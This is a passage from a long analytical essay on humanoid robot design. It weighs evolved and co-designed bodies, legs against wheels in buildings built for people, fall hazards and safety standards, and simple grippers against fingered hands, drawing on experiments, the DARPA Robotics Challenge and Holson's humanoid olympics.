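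The most informative experiment for this dispute is in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021). The simulated robots had a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs on motorised hinges, with the left side mirroring the right. Each run began with 576 random bodies. A neural network learned to control each body from scratch over 5 million steps of practice, and its final score was the body's fitness.

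The program then held small tournaments. In each one, it picked four bodies at random, copied the fittest with a change such as an extra pair of limbs, trained a new controller for the copy, and removed the oldest body from the population. The copy inherited none of the skill its parent had learned. A run went through about 4,000 bodies in less than 16 hours.

Gupta and colleagues ran this process on flat ground, on rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, and on the same rough ground with a box the robot had to push to a target. They took the ten best bodies from each setting and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as patrolling, climbing a slope and moving a ball.

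Bodies from the box-pushing setting beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from rough ground without the box beat the flat-ground ones on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but handled objects about equally well. When the researchers cut practice to a fifth, both groups' advantage grew.

The harder settings produced more stable bodies that wasted less energy, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that such bodies are easier to control. The average learning time needed to reach a set score also halved within ten generations, even though the scoring didn't reward fast learning. Gupta and colleagues call this a form of the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution can gradually build in what earlier generations had to learn. Wells invokes the same effect to connect tool use with the hand.

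Varied surroundings favoured versatile bodies in this experiment, but not especially human ones. Some robots had two legs, others three or four, and only some had arms. Robots from rough ground were longer and lower than those from flat ground, so if anything the difficult terrain discouraged tall bodies. The robots that pushed boxes developed forward-reaching arms that worked like pincers.

The simulation's rules and tasks also restricted which bodies could appear. Limbs could grow only downwards from their parent limb, no joint could spin like a wheel, and pushing a box didn't require fingers. The experiment is decent evidence that a demanding environment produces adaptable bodies, but it can't show whether legs work better than wheels, or five fingers better than two.

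### Later experiments

More recent work complicates even the result about versatility. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) introduced LOKI, a method that deliberately maintains many different kinds of body throughout the search. It evolved them only on flat ground, yet they beat bodies from Gupta and colleagues' method on six of eight new tasks. Different clusters of bodies, each with its own controller, suited different tasks. Variety in the search may therefore partly substitute for variety in the surroundings, and the result looks more like a set of specialized bodies than a single all-purpose one.

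*Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) found that which bodies performed best also depended on the training rules. It trained 100 bodies, evolved by Gupta and colleagues' method, to walk forward on flat ground. Under a strict rule, a trial ended once the robot sank below a certain height. Under a "reset-free" rule, the trial continued, so the controller had to deal with having fallen over. This is a problem for comparing robot shapes, because a body that does best when it is reset after each fall may do worse than others when it has to recover alone.

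Researchers who want an upright robot generally make uprightness an explicit goal. One task in *ECo-MoE* (2026) rewarded robots for moving while upright, and it was harder than crossing the same flat ground in any posture. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a humanoid produced by co-design, but the process started from a standard digital model of the human body and scored designs on how closely they matched human structure and movement. Because the search aimed for a human shape, its result isn't evidence that an open-ended search would produce one.

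Most of these experiments concern locomotion. Co-design for handling objects is still at an early stage, but *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) directly compares generalists with specialists. It evolved separate robots to rotate an object, flip a cube, pick something up, hold a hammer and hang from a bar, and then evolved one body for all five tasks. Each task had its own controller, so the comparison mostly tested differences between the bodies.

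The generalist's performance relative to the specialist varied widely by task. It flipped the cube more often and hung from the bar nearly as long, but it dropped the hammer in one trial in five, compared with one in thirty for the specialist, and rotated objects at a quarter of the specialist's rate. The generalist came from a single evolutionary run, so another run might produce different weaknesses.

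A robot designed to do well at several goals need not be an average of the robots that are best at each one. *MOCHA* (2026) designed simulated cheetah-like robots for several goals at once, and its best all-rounder looked and performed much like the specialist for height. The paper describes this result as far from obvious in advance. A human-like body could conceivably also be an unexpectedly good all-rounder for indoor work, but none of these experiments has searched for a good all-rounder under indoor conditions.

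In *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement*, Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025) want humanoid builders to adopt co-design, but they acknowledge that nearly all recent research treats the humanoid's body as fixed. There are practical reasons for keeping it fixed. Lengthening a thigh moves the centre of mass and changes how the whole robot behaves, and testing the change requires rebuilding hardware. A fixed design also lets laboratories share data, reuse controllers and accumulate evidence about its safety. These are good reasons to standardise on one body, but they would apply equally to a wheeled one.

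### The surroundings came later

A defender of humanoids can accept nearly all of this. The case that Adcock and others make depends only on people having built warehouses, kitchens and tools around the body they had, so evolution need not have produced a good design for warehouse work. The human body suits indoor life because people made indoor spaces to fit it, and this would be equally true if our ancestors had stood up for a different reason.

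Stone tools may be an early example. At first, the hand had to grip the stone directly. Later, people fixed stone to handles, and *Hafted technologies likely reduced stone tool-related selective pressures* argues that this likely eased the pressure on the hand to adapt. People could then reshape the handle to fit the hand.

This reply defeats the argument from origins, but it applies only to the bodily features that our surroundings fit. Buildings suit a person's height, width, reach and stride, and handles suit the size and strength of a hand, but corridors weren't designed around heel-strike or endurance running. Liu, Yue and colleagues likewise note that compatibility with human infrastructure constrains a humanoid's dimensions. A wheeled humanoid could match many of those dimensions without legs. Because the fit comes from how people designed their surroundings, an owner can also remove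 it, as Amazon did in its warehouses.

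## Legs or wheels: moving through buildings made for people

A wheeled humanoid can match a person's height and reach, so the case for legs depends on the parts of a building that wheels can't get to. Many arguments for humanoids mix the benefits of legs with those of human height and reach. For example, *Yes, We Do Want Humanoid Robots*, a post on the blog Pointers Gone Wild, argues that a wheeled robot would struggle with stairs, steep streets, narrow doorways, getting into a robotaxi and unplugging a cable under a desk.

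Ordinary wheels can't climb stairs, and getting into a car probably takes legs. But a narrow doorway is a problem for any wide robot, whether it has legs or wheels, and reaching a cable under a desk takes a waist that bends and a long enough arm. Wheels can climb steep streets, as cars do, although a tall robot would need a wide base to avoid tipping over.

### What a building demands

Wheelchair users provide the best evidence of how much of a building is accessible on wheels. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) sets minimum dimensions for the routes they use. The table compares some of the limits in the U.S. Access Board's *Americans with Disabilities Act Accessibility Standards* with what a robot would need in the same place.

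| Part of the building | ADA limit | What a robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | At least 915 mm wide, or 815 mm at short pinch points | A narrow body |
| Doorway | At least 815 mm clear | A narrow body |
| Door handle | 865 to 1,220 mm above the floor | An arm at about human height |
| Interior hinged door (not a fire door) | Opens with a push or pull of at most 22 newtons | A modest push that doesn't tip the robot over |
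| Threshold | At most 13 mm high | Wheels more than about 3 cm tall, or legs |
| Ramp | Rises at most 1 in 12 | Enough motor power, and brakes |

None of these requires legs. The figure for thresholds comes from LaBarbera's rule of thumb that a wheel may fail to climb anything taller than about 40% of its height. By the same rule, climbing a stair 18 cm high would require a wheel at least 45 cm in diameter, which is more than the depth of the step it would have to stand on.

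Ramps are too long to replace stairs between floors. A ramp with a slope of 1 in 12 needs 36 metres to climb 3 metres, plus the level landings that the rules require after every 760 mm of rise. In practice a wheeled robot changes floors by lift, so it must be able to call one and fit inside.

A robot can reach high shelves if it has a tall torso or a column that goes up and down. The ADA's reach limits, generally 1,220 mm, are low because they are based on a seated person, so they don't indicate how high a standing wheeled robot could reach.

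The exceptions in the ADA rules matter more for this dispute than the limits do. Private buildings with fewer than three storeys, or with less than about 280 square metres per storey, mostly don't need a step-free route between floors, though some do, including shopping centres and doctors' offices. A one-storey building doesn't need a step-free route to its mezzanine. Disabled workers must be able to approach, enter and leave employee-only areas, but the rules don't guarantee them access to every workstation. Large machines can have their own stairs and raised walkways. A small two-storey workshop can therefore comply with the law even if a wheeled robot can't reach its upper floor.

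The ADA also does not cover most private houses, and many older buildings fall short of its standards. But the claim that the world is built for human bodies is a weak argument for legs in offices, hospitals, shops and large warehouses, because the law already requires owners to make much of that space accessible on wheels.

### How a robot stays upright

A robot is in static balance when its centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. A four-wheeled cart has static balance, so it stays up with its motors off. A robot in dynamic balance stays up only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, as a person does when walking. Wheels don't guarantee static balance, since a robot on two side-by-side wheels also has to keep correcting itself.

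A robot that relies on static balance needs a large footprint. Suppose a 100 kg wheeled humanoid has its centre of mass 0.8 m above the floor and holds a 10 kg box 0.8 m in front of its middle. The box moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 7 cm. Braking at 2 metres per second squared has the same effect as a further 16 cm shift, and facing down a 1-in-12 ramp adds about 7 cm. To stay upright under all three at once, the robot needs a base that extends 30 cm from the middle. If the arms can reach in any direction, the base must be at least 60 cm across.

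A base of that size still fits through an 815 mm doorway, but not through a gap that a person would turn sideways to pass. The designer can shrink the base by putting the batteries low or by making the robot brake more gently.

A robot in dynamic balance can have a smaller base because it can move its feet. Engineers often treat a walking body as an upside-down pendulum and calculate its capture point, the spot where it must put a foot in order to come to rest. The distance from the centre of mass to that spot is

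d = v × √(h/g)

where v is the body's horizontal speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a shove sets a robot moving at 0.5 m/s and its centre of mass is 0.9 m high, the foot has to land about 15 cm further on. A robot that can get a foot there in time recovers, and one whose foot hits a pallet falls over.

### Are factories flat?

In his article for Agility Robotics, Jonathan Hurst argues that legs give a robot a narrow footprint, a high reach and quick feet, an argument that depends on this kind of balance. He adds that an upright torso can lean in the direction of acceleration, as a sprinter's does, and even claims that legs can be far more stable than wheels.

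A legged robot can recover from some shoves that would knock over a wheeled cart, because it can take a step to catch itself and the cart can't reposition its wheels. But the cart stays upright under smaller shoves that would make a legged robot step, and it doesn't need a working controller to do so.

Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute objects to legs in industry because factories are flat. Factory owners have spent a century levelling floors for trolleys and forklifts. A legged robot seldom uses the main advantage of legs on such a floor, but it has to balance all day.

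Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, told Koetsier in an interview for *Boston Dynamics* that many factories are less flat than they first look. A robot may have to cross the gap between a loading dock and a trailer, or climb stairs to a mezzanine. He also said that a mobile base has to be large in every direction if its arm may reach in any direction, while a two-legged robot can stay thin from front to back and squeeze through tight spaces.

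The mezzanine is his best example, and the exceptions in the ADA rules support it. The dock gap is a weaker example, because Boston Dynamics' own Stretch works inside trucks and runs on wheels. Warehouses can lay a metal plate across the gap, as they already do for forklifts.

Rodriguez also argues that legs aren't much more complicated than wheels. A base that can roll in any direction usually has four wheels, each with one motor to drive it and another to steer it. He called that total of eight motors almost the same as the number in two legs. But a humanoid leg often has six powered joints, so two legs may need twelve motors. He was also comparing legs with an elaborate base. A simpler one rests on unpowered castors and steers by turning two driven wheels at different speeds. It needs only two motors, though it can't slide sideways.

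Not all companies that build humanoids prioritize legs. Koetsier reports that an executive at Apptronik, which makes the humanoid Apollo, said the company expects wheels to do "most of the job" but that "legs have a higher ceiling". This seems about right for industry, since a firm with a level floor and a lift has little reason to pay for legs unless its workers climb stairs several times an hour.

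### Energy and battery life

Engineers calculate cost of transport (CoT) as

CoT = P / (m × g × v)

where P is the power the robot uses, m is its mass and v is its speed. The bottom of the fraction is the power it would take to lift the robot straight up at the speed it is travelling. A CoT of 1 therefore means that moving a metre along the floor takes as much energy as lifting the robot a metre. A person walking uses about 3.2 joules per kilogram per metre, which works out at roughly 0.33.

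The numbers in this example are illustrative and not taken from any product. Suppose a 70 kg legged humanoid uses 350 watts to walk at 1.2 m/s. Its weight times its speed is 70 × 9.81 × 1.2, or 824 watts, so its CoT is 350 divided by 824, or 0.42. A 100 kg wheeled humanoid moving at the same speed on smooth concrete might use 60 watts, about a sixth of the power, even though it is heavier. Its CoT is 60 divided by 1,177, or 0.05.

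A working robot also has to power its computers, sensors and arms. If those take 150 watts whether the robot has legs or wheels, the relative gap in total power use is much smaller.

| | Legged, 70 kg | Wheeled, 100 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Power for moving | 350 W | 60 W |
| Power for everything else | 150 W | 150 W |
| CoT, moving only | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| CoT, all power | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Time on a 2 kWh battery | 4 hours | 9.5 hours |
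| Energy for an eight-hour shift | 4 kWh | 1.7 kWh |

On these assumptions, the wheeled robot finishes an eight-hour shift on one battery and the legged robot needs a second. Even a robot that walked as efficiently as a person would use about 270 watts to move, and the same battery would last a little under five hours.

The difference in energy use grows further when a robot spends much of its shift standing at a bench. A wheeled robot can lock its wheels and use no energy to stay in place. If a legged robot stands with bent knees, its motors have to support its weight, and they draw current even when nothing moves. Agility Robotics expects future humanoids to keep their knees nearly straight for this reason. Hurst also wants them to land on the heel, which cushions the impact and lets the knee start to bend, and to push off with the toe, which adds energy to the next stride. Many robots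 have flat metal plates for feet, which can't do this well.

Battery life alone will rarely decide a purchase, because swapping a battery takes only a few minutes, though it does require buying spare batteries and chargers. A bigger battery isn't a simple fix for a legged robot, because the legs have to carry the extra weight. A wheeled robot can hold that weight in its base, which makes it harder to tip over.

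### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge final in June 2015 is the nearest thing to a fair comparison of robot bodies on the same tasks. Twenty-three teams sent robots through a mock disaster site in Pomona, California, with an hour to complete eight tasks. The robots had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs. Human operators helped from a distance.

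| Place | Robot | Body | Tasks done | Time (min:s) | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DRC-HUBO | Humanoid that can kneel onto wheels | 8 | 44:28 | Nearly fell |
| 2 | Running Man (an Atlas) | Two legs | 8 | 50:26 | Fell, including on the stairs |
| 3 | CHIMP | Four limbs with tracks | 8 | 55:15 | Fell and got up |
| 4 | Momaro | Four legs with wheels | 7 | 34:00 | Nearly fell |
| 7 | Warner (an Atlas) | Two legs | 7 | 56:06 | None |

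The winner, DRC-HUBO, came from the South Korean university KAIST. It stood 1.8 metres tall and weighed 80 kg, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency's challenge*. Gizmag explained that when the robot knelt, its lower legs formed a stable platform with wheels at the knees and ankles, so it could roll. It could then stand up to walk or to reach something high. The team's leader, Jun Ho Oh, told IEEE Spectrum that walking on two legs was not yet stable: "One single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic." Oh considered several ways to reduce the risk, and wheels on the knees were the simplest.

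*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* is the most detailed account of the contest. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, most of them from the team behind Warner, collected the teams' own explanations of their errors and reviewed the videos. They concluded that robots combining legs with wheels did very well where floors were flat and debris was light. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Atlas was top-heavy, and its arms were too weak to lift it reliably.

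CHIMP could get up after falling, which saved it a ten-minute penalty, according to Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. But its builders had expected it not to fall. Atkeson and colleagues were surprised by how often wheeled and tracked robots fell, nearly fell or got stuck. A wide base evidently isn't enough to keep a robot upright when it is pulling on a door or driving over rubble.

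In the rubble task, teams could choose between tilted concrete blocks and loose debris. The two-legged robots that reached it all walked over the blocks, because shuffling through debris tended to jam their feet. Robots with wheels chose the debris, and CHIMP pushed straight through it. Some four-legged designs avoided both the blocks and the stairs, although engineers had promoted such designs as better on rough ground.

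Momaro was one of the robots that skipped the stairs, which it couldn't climb. It did the other seven tasks in 34 minutes, ten minutes less than the winner took for all eight. Its result illustrates the trade-off between speed and the ability to climb stairs. How much that ability matters depends on the building, but at a disaster site a robot without it could fail the whole mission.

The contest is weaker evidence about which body works best than the rankings suggest. Seven teams used essentially the same body, an Atlas, and completed 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0 tasks. The top six teams all made major operator errors that led to falls, long delays or failed tasks. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. They considered operator error the biggest threat to stability, and attributed Warner's clean record partly to a decision not to rush.

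Warner also had an automatic check for errors. It estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and used them to correct the capture point. When the corrected point strayed too far, the robot froze and its operator took over. In a rehearsal, the check detected that the robot had caught on a door frame while stepping sideways, and kept both feet on the ground. None of the robots in the final held the stair railing or put a hand on a wall, though the course offered both and people do this without thinking on difficult stairs.

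Walking has improved a lot since then. Rodriguez told Koetsier that balance and locomotion are "not that difficult anymore", and race results suggest the same. At the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, 21 robots started and only one finished within the limit of three hours and ten minutes. Many overheated or fell. A year later more than 300 took part, and the fastest finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record.

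A road race tests speed and endurance on a prepared surface, so it doesn't show how reliably a robot would climb a cluttered staircase while carrying a box. But it does make the falls of 2015 poor evidence about today's robots. Saving energy and improving safety are better reasons to add wheels to a humanoid's knees than an inability to walk, which few engineers would now give as their reason.

### What happens when a robot falls

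Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, partly because of how these robots recover their balance. When one begins to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to move them quickly. If the recovery works, the legs push against the floor and get rid of that energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, heavy metal limbs are moving fast through the air and may hit someone.

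He also worries about size. Small humanoids seem fairly safe, but he argues that full-size ones are much more dangerous. If every length in a robot doubles, its volume and mass increase eightfold, and he reasons that its motors must supply eight times as much energy. If every length grows by half, the factor is about 3.4. He adds that the increase could be even larger, because a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows more slowly than its mass, so larger robots need proportionally thicker limbs.

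The energy of a simple fall grows even faster with size than Brooks's figure. A standing robot stores energy equal to m × g × h, where h is the height of its centre of mass, and releases most of it when it falls to the floor. If every length doubles, the mass increases eightfold and the height doubles, so the energy increases sixteenfold, which is the fourth power of the change in size.

In real robots, stored energy doesn't rise quite so steeply with height. A 35 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.65 m stores about 220 joules. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m stores about 620 joules, or 2.8 times as much. If the larger robot were an exact enlargement of the smaller one, it would weigh about 93 kg and store 3.7 times as much. The 70 kg robot still stores as much energy as a 10 kg weight releases when dropped from more than 6 metres. Only part of that energy would go into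 a person the robot landed on, but it could be enough to injure them badly.

A 100 kg wheeled robot rolling at 1.2 m/s has only 72 joules of kinetic energy. It may have as much gravitational potential energy as a legged robot, but that energy isn't released unless the robot tips over.

The difference is greatest when a robot loses power. The standard way to make a machine safe is to cut its power. A wheeled robot in static balance can have brakes that close when the current stops, so it halts and stays upright. Without power, a balancing robot's controller can no longer correct its posture, so the robot falls and the emergency stop causes the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

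A reader suggested to Brooks that a falling robot could cut its own motors to stop flailing. Brooks replied that by then the limbs are already moving fast, "like an axe falling on you". A more promising approach is for the robot to kneel or sit before its motors switch off. That works only if the battery, joints and controller still function, and an emergency stop shouldn't have to assume they do. Atkeson and colleagues suggested making robots lighter and softer, with something like flesh, so that falls do less harm.

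Falls also have to be very rare. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that gets 99% of its movements right still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Walking has to be even more reliable. A robot that covers 10 km in a shift, at 60 cm a step, takes nearly 17,000 steps. If it fell once in a million steps, it would fall about once every 60 shifts, and a warehouse with a hundred such robots would average one or two falls per shift.

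### Safety standards and work beside people

No published international standard yet covers balancing robots in factories and warehouses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed the gaps in the existing rules when it considered a proposal for one. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial settings. A separate draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots.

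ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. Its subject is robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. A wheeled humanoid on a stable base falls outside the definition, so its maker can use existing rules.

The standard is still some way from publication. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1* from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting the committee's members. Drafts normally go through at least one more round of voting after that. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe, which began in January 2026. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will follow separately.

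Companies can deploy legged robots in the meantime, usually by keeping people away from them. A commenter on Brooks's essay who appears to work for Agility Robotics defended this practice, pointing out that factories have long kept industrial robots in work cells, separated from staff by fences or other means. The commenter called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could safely leave its cell in an industrial setting. Brooks's reply suggested that he doubted this estimate.

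Agility Robotics has made some progress within those limits. Its *Digit Passes OSHA-Recognized Safety Field Inspection at Ecommerce Customer Fulfillment Site* reports that Digit passed an on-site evaluation by a test laboratory that the US workplace safety regulator recognises. The evaluation covered mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards, and passing it let the company extend Digit's work to recycling empty totes. But the approval applies only to that site and doesn't establish that people can safely walk next to the robot.

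If a warehouse has to keep a humanoid in a separate, level, fenced area, legs lose much of their purpose, because the robot isn't using the stairs or narrow aisles that people use. A wheeled robot could probably do the same job. Legs will be more useful once robots can share those spaces with people.

Legs are most useful in homes, where safety is also hardest to ensure. Many homes have steps and no lift, and a robot working in the kitchen can't be fenced off from the people who live there. ISO 25785-1 doesn't apply to homes. Agility Robotics expects humanoids to reach homes last, after they have proved safe enough to trust around children and pets.

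## Hands or grippers: handling objects

The number of jobs a robot can do depends more on what it can handle than on how it gets around. Legs or wheels bring it to its work, but the work nearly always means moving or changing an object, and this is where jobs differ most. A cook and an electrician cross a room in the same way but do quite different things once they get there.

Robots have improved faster at moving than at handling things. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) points out that folding laundry is still harder for robots than the record-breaking run in Beijing. More than 2,000 robots competed in 50 events at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, wrote afterwards that robots are now faster than people, but that some of the more mundane events showed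 more about how the technology will eventually help people.

### Three ways to hold an object

A two-jaw gripper squeezes an object between two fingers that slide together. One motor usually drives both, so the gripper has a single degree of freedom, according to *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025). Friction does the holding. If each jaw presses with a force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, the grip can support a weight of up to

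W = 2 × μ × N

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each jaw must press on a 1 kg bottle with about 10 newtons, plus a margin for sudden movements. Jaws are worse at resisting a twist, so a hammer gripped by its handle tends to rotate about the two small patches where the jaws touch it. *Grasp EveryThing (GET)* (2025) tested a three-fingered gripper that still had only one degree of freedom. With a person operating the arm, it did better than ordinary jaws at swinging a toy hammer and spreading peanut butter.

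A suction cup needs only one exposed face to grip an object. A pump or a jet of compressed air lowers the pressure inside the cup, and the surrounding air pushes the object against it with a force equal to the pressure difference times the cup's area. A cup 4 cm across, at 60 kilopascals below atmospheric pressure, pulls with about 75 newtons, enough in principle to hold 7 kg. But the cup has to form a seal with the object. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites tests in which success fell from 98% on basic objects to 58% on deliberately difficult ones. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages and suction cups have evolved together, so cups now pick up those packages faster and more easily than anything else.

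A many-jointed hand touches an object at several points and can move some fingers while the rest of the hand keeps its grip. Another work titled *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of using a spray bottle, where the hand supports the bottle, one finger pulls the trigger and the wrist keeps the nozzle aimed.

The human hand has about 24 degrees of freedom and more than 30 muscles, and a strong man in his late twenties can grip with over 600 newtons. These figures come from *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri et al., 2025), which compares human hands with commercial robot hands. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, one of the most advanced robot hands, also has 24 degrees of freedom, 20 of them controllable. But robot hands tend to give up force to gain dexterity. Electric motors deliver about 100 watts per kilogram and muscle about 500, so it is hard to fit enough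 power into a hand-sized device.

| | Two-jaw gripper | Suction cup | Many-jointed hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds by | Squeezing and friction | Air pressure on a sealed surface | Several contacts that can move separately |
| Degrees of freedom | Usually 1 | None in the cup itself | Roughly 6 to 24 |
| What limits the force | Friction, and twisting loads | Cup area and leaks | Small motors, thin tendons |
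| Usual sensing | Jaw position and motor current, sometimes a camera | Air pressure, which reveals a leak | Joint positions, with touch sensors on some |
| Lifetime | Typically millions of cycles | The rubber cup is a cheap part that wears out | Over 400,000 cycles in one laboratory test |

Jaw grippers date from the mid-1960s and are still the most common robot hands. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

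Simple devices have a good record in competitions too. Fabisch and colleagues report that the first winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge used suction, and that no team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge used a human-like hand with a motor for every joint. The winner of the Cybathlon race for people with arm prostheses wore a hook powered by the wearer's body. A human brain controlled every device in that race, so poor software can't explain why the more elaborate hands lost.

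### Brooks's argument about touch

Humanoid companies hope that a network trained on enough recordings of hands at work will become dexterous, as language models became fluent by training on text. Brooks objects that earlier successes of machine learning did not start from raw signals. Speech recognition starts from sound that engineers have split into frequency bands, using methods from research on which parts of a voice a telephone must carry. Image networks copy a structure that biologists found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented so that others could read their words later.

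In each case, people already knew how to record the signal and replay it so that someone could make sense of it, but nobody can yet do this for touch.

Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long.

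The data that companies collect contains almost no information about touch. Tesla's workers wear rigs with five cameras while they do everyday tasks, and Figure has announced that it will teach its robots from first-person video. Teleoperation adds little, because the operator feels hardly anything of what the robot touches. Brooks concludes that if dexterity depends on touch, robots won't learn it from these recordings, however many there are.

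He also doubts that the networks learn the right kind of policy. Their policies react only to the latest sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it based on what they feel.

### Can a robot do without touch?

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what a task requires from what people use to do it. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, using skills she had learned with full feeling. One reader told Brooks that losing a sense is different from never having had it, because an algorithm can learn the same task from other inputs.

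Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. His own example of a task that needs touch is reaching into a bag he can't see into, recognising the objects and pulling out the right one. He is surely right about the bag, and a mechanic feeling for a bolt behind an engine needs touch too, but a lot of paid work is done on a bench in plain view.

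Brooks accepts that other sensors might substitute for touch, but he objects to betting on ordinary colour cameras alone. Some commercial touch sensors use a small camera behind a soft gel to record how the gel deforms. Others embed magnets in rubber and measure how far the magnets shift, which reveals sideways force as well as pressure. Fabisch and colleagues describe such sensors as still fairly expensive and not always good enough for practical use. Of the 128 combinations of robot hand and research paper they reviewed, only 18 used touch.

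Researchers have also begun to record touch along with movement. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers, sensors on the robot hand record each contact, and the wearer feels some resistance at the joints. Brooks considers this a step beyond video, but far short of capturing everything a person feels. If companies adopt devices like it, his complaint about the data will no longer apply, even if he is right about touch.

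A third reader objected to his argument by pointing out that language models became fluent without ever experiencing the things that words refer to, so video might likewise be enough to teach robots to use their hands. But the same reader acknowledged that the internet has nothing for dexterity comparable to its vast supply of text.

### Holson's fifteen tasks

Benjie Holson designed his humanoid olympics around much the same gaps. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* lists four weaknesses of current robots: no force feedback at the wrist, limited control of the fingers beyond opening and closing, no sense of touch, and precision of only 1 to 3 cm. Holson chose tasks that he expected would force developers to fix these. Robots on wheels could enter, and entrants had to submit an uncut video at normal speed of the robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson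 did.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier form |
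| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Most of the successes came from machines without fingered hands. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robot arms with simple grippers, fixed in place for some tasks and mounted on a mobile base for others. The company trained its existing model further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data.

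On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A comparison model without the company's earlier robot training never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks, a total that seems to include the orange. The company doesn't count the orange because its robot used a metal tool, which the rules forbade.

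Holson visited the company and learned that its robots had no force sensors, which he had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would require. A camera on the wrist records the rubber on the fingers bending and the bread giving way under the knife, and the network infers the force from these images. Holson told Scientific American that this works far better than he expected.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn contact-heavy tasks from cameras. It is also good evidence that those tasks don't need five fingers, since Holson had chosen several of them because he thought a simple gripper would struggle. He wrote that the spray bottle, for example, would need a strong finger that moves independently.

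A robot that fails to make a sandwich about half the time is still not much use. Physical Intelligence says it could have done more to raise the success rate, and it has a separate method for making skills faster and more reliable through practice, so 52% isn't the upper limit. But the company didn't test whether touch sensors would have raised the rate. Brooks could reasonably reply that robots need touch to go from managing a task sometimes to managing it nearly always. Holson himself warns that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

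The hardware failed at two gold-medal tasks, but neither failure shows that a robot needs a human hand. The gripper was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve, but a slimmer one might fit, and the company hopes to fix this in its next version. The gripper also couldn't peel an orange unaided, but it succeeded with a peeler.

The key task is a better argument for fingers. In Holson's original version, a bunch of keys was dropped into one hand, which then had to find the right key and line it up without help. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table and used both grippers to turn it around. A second arm can often substitute for extra fingers in this way, but not while it is holding a door or a bag of shopping.

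Holson's harder set of tasks, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, depends more on how a hand is built. A robot must turn to page 67 of a paperback it is holding, throw a yo-yo, drive a nail flush with a standard hammer, and sort five playing cards while keeping them hidden from an opponent. He now says robots have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

### What fingers add

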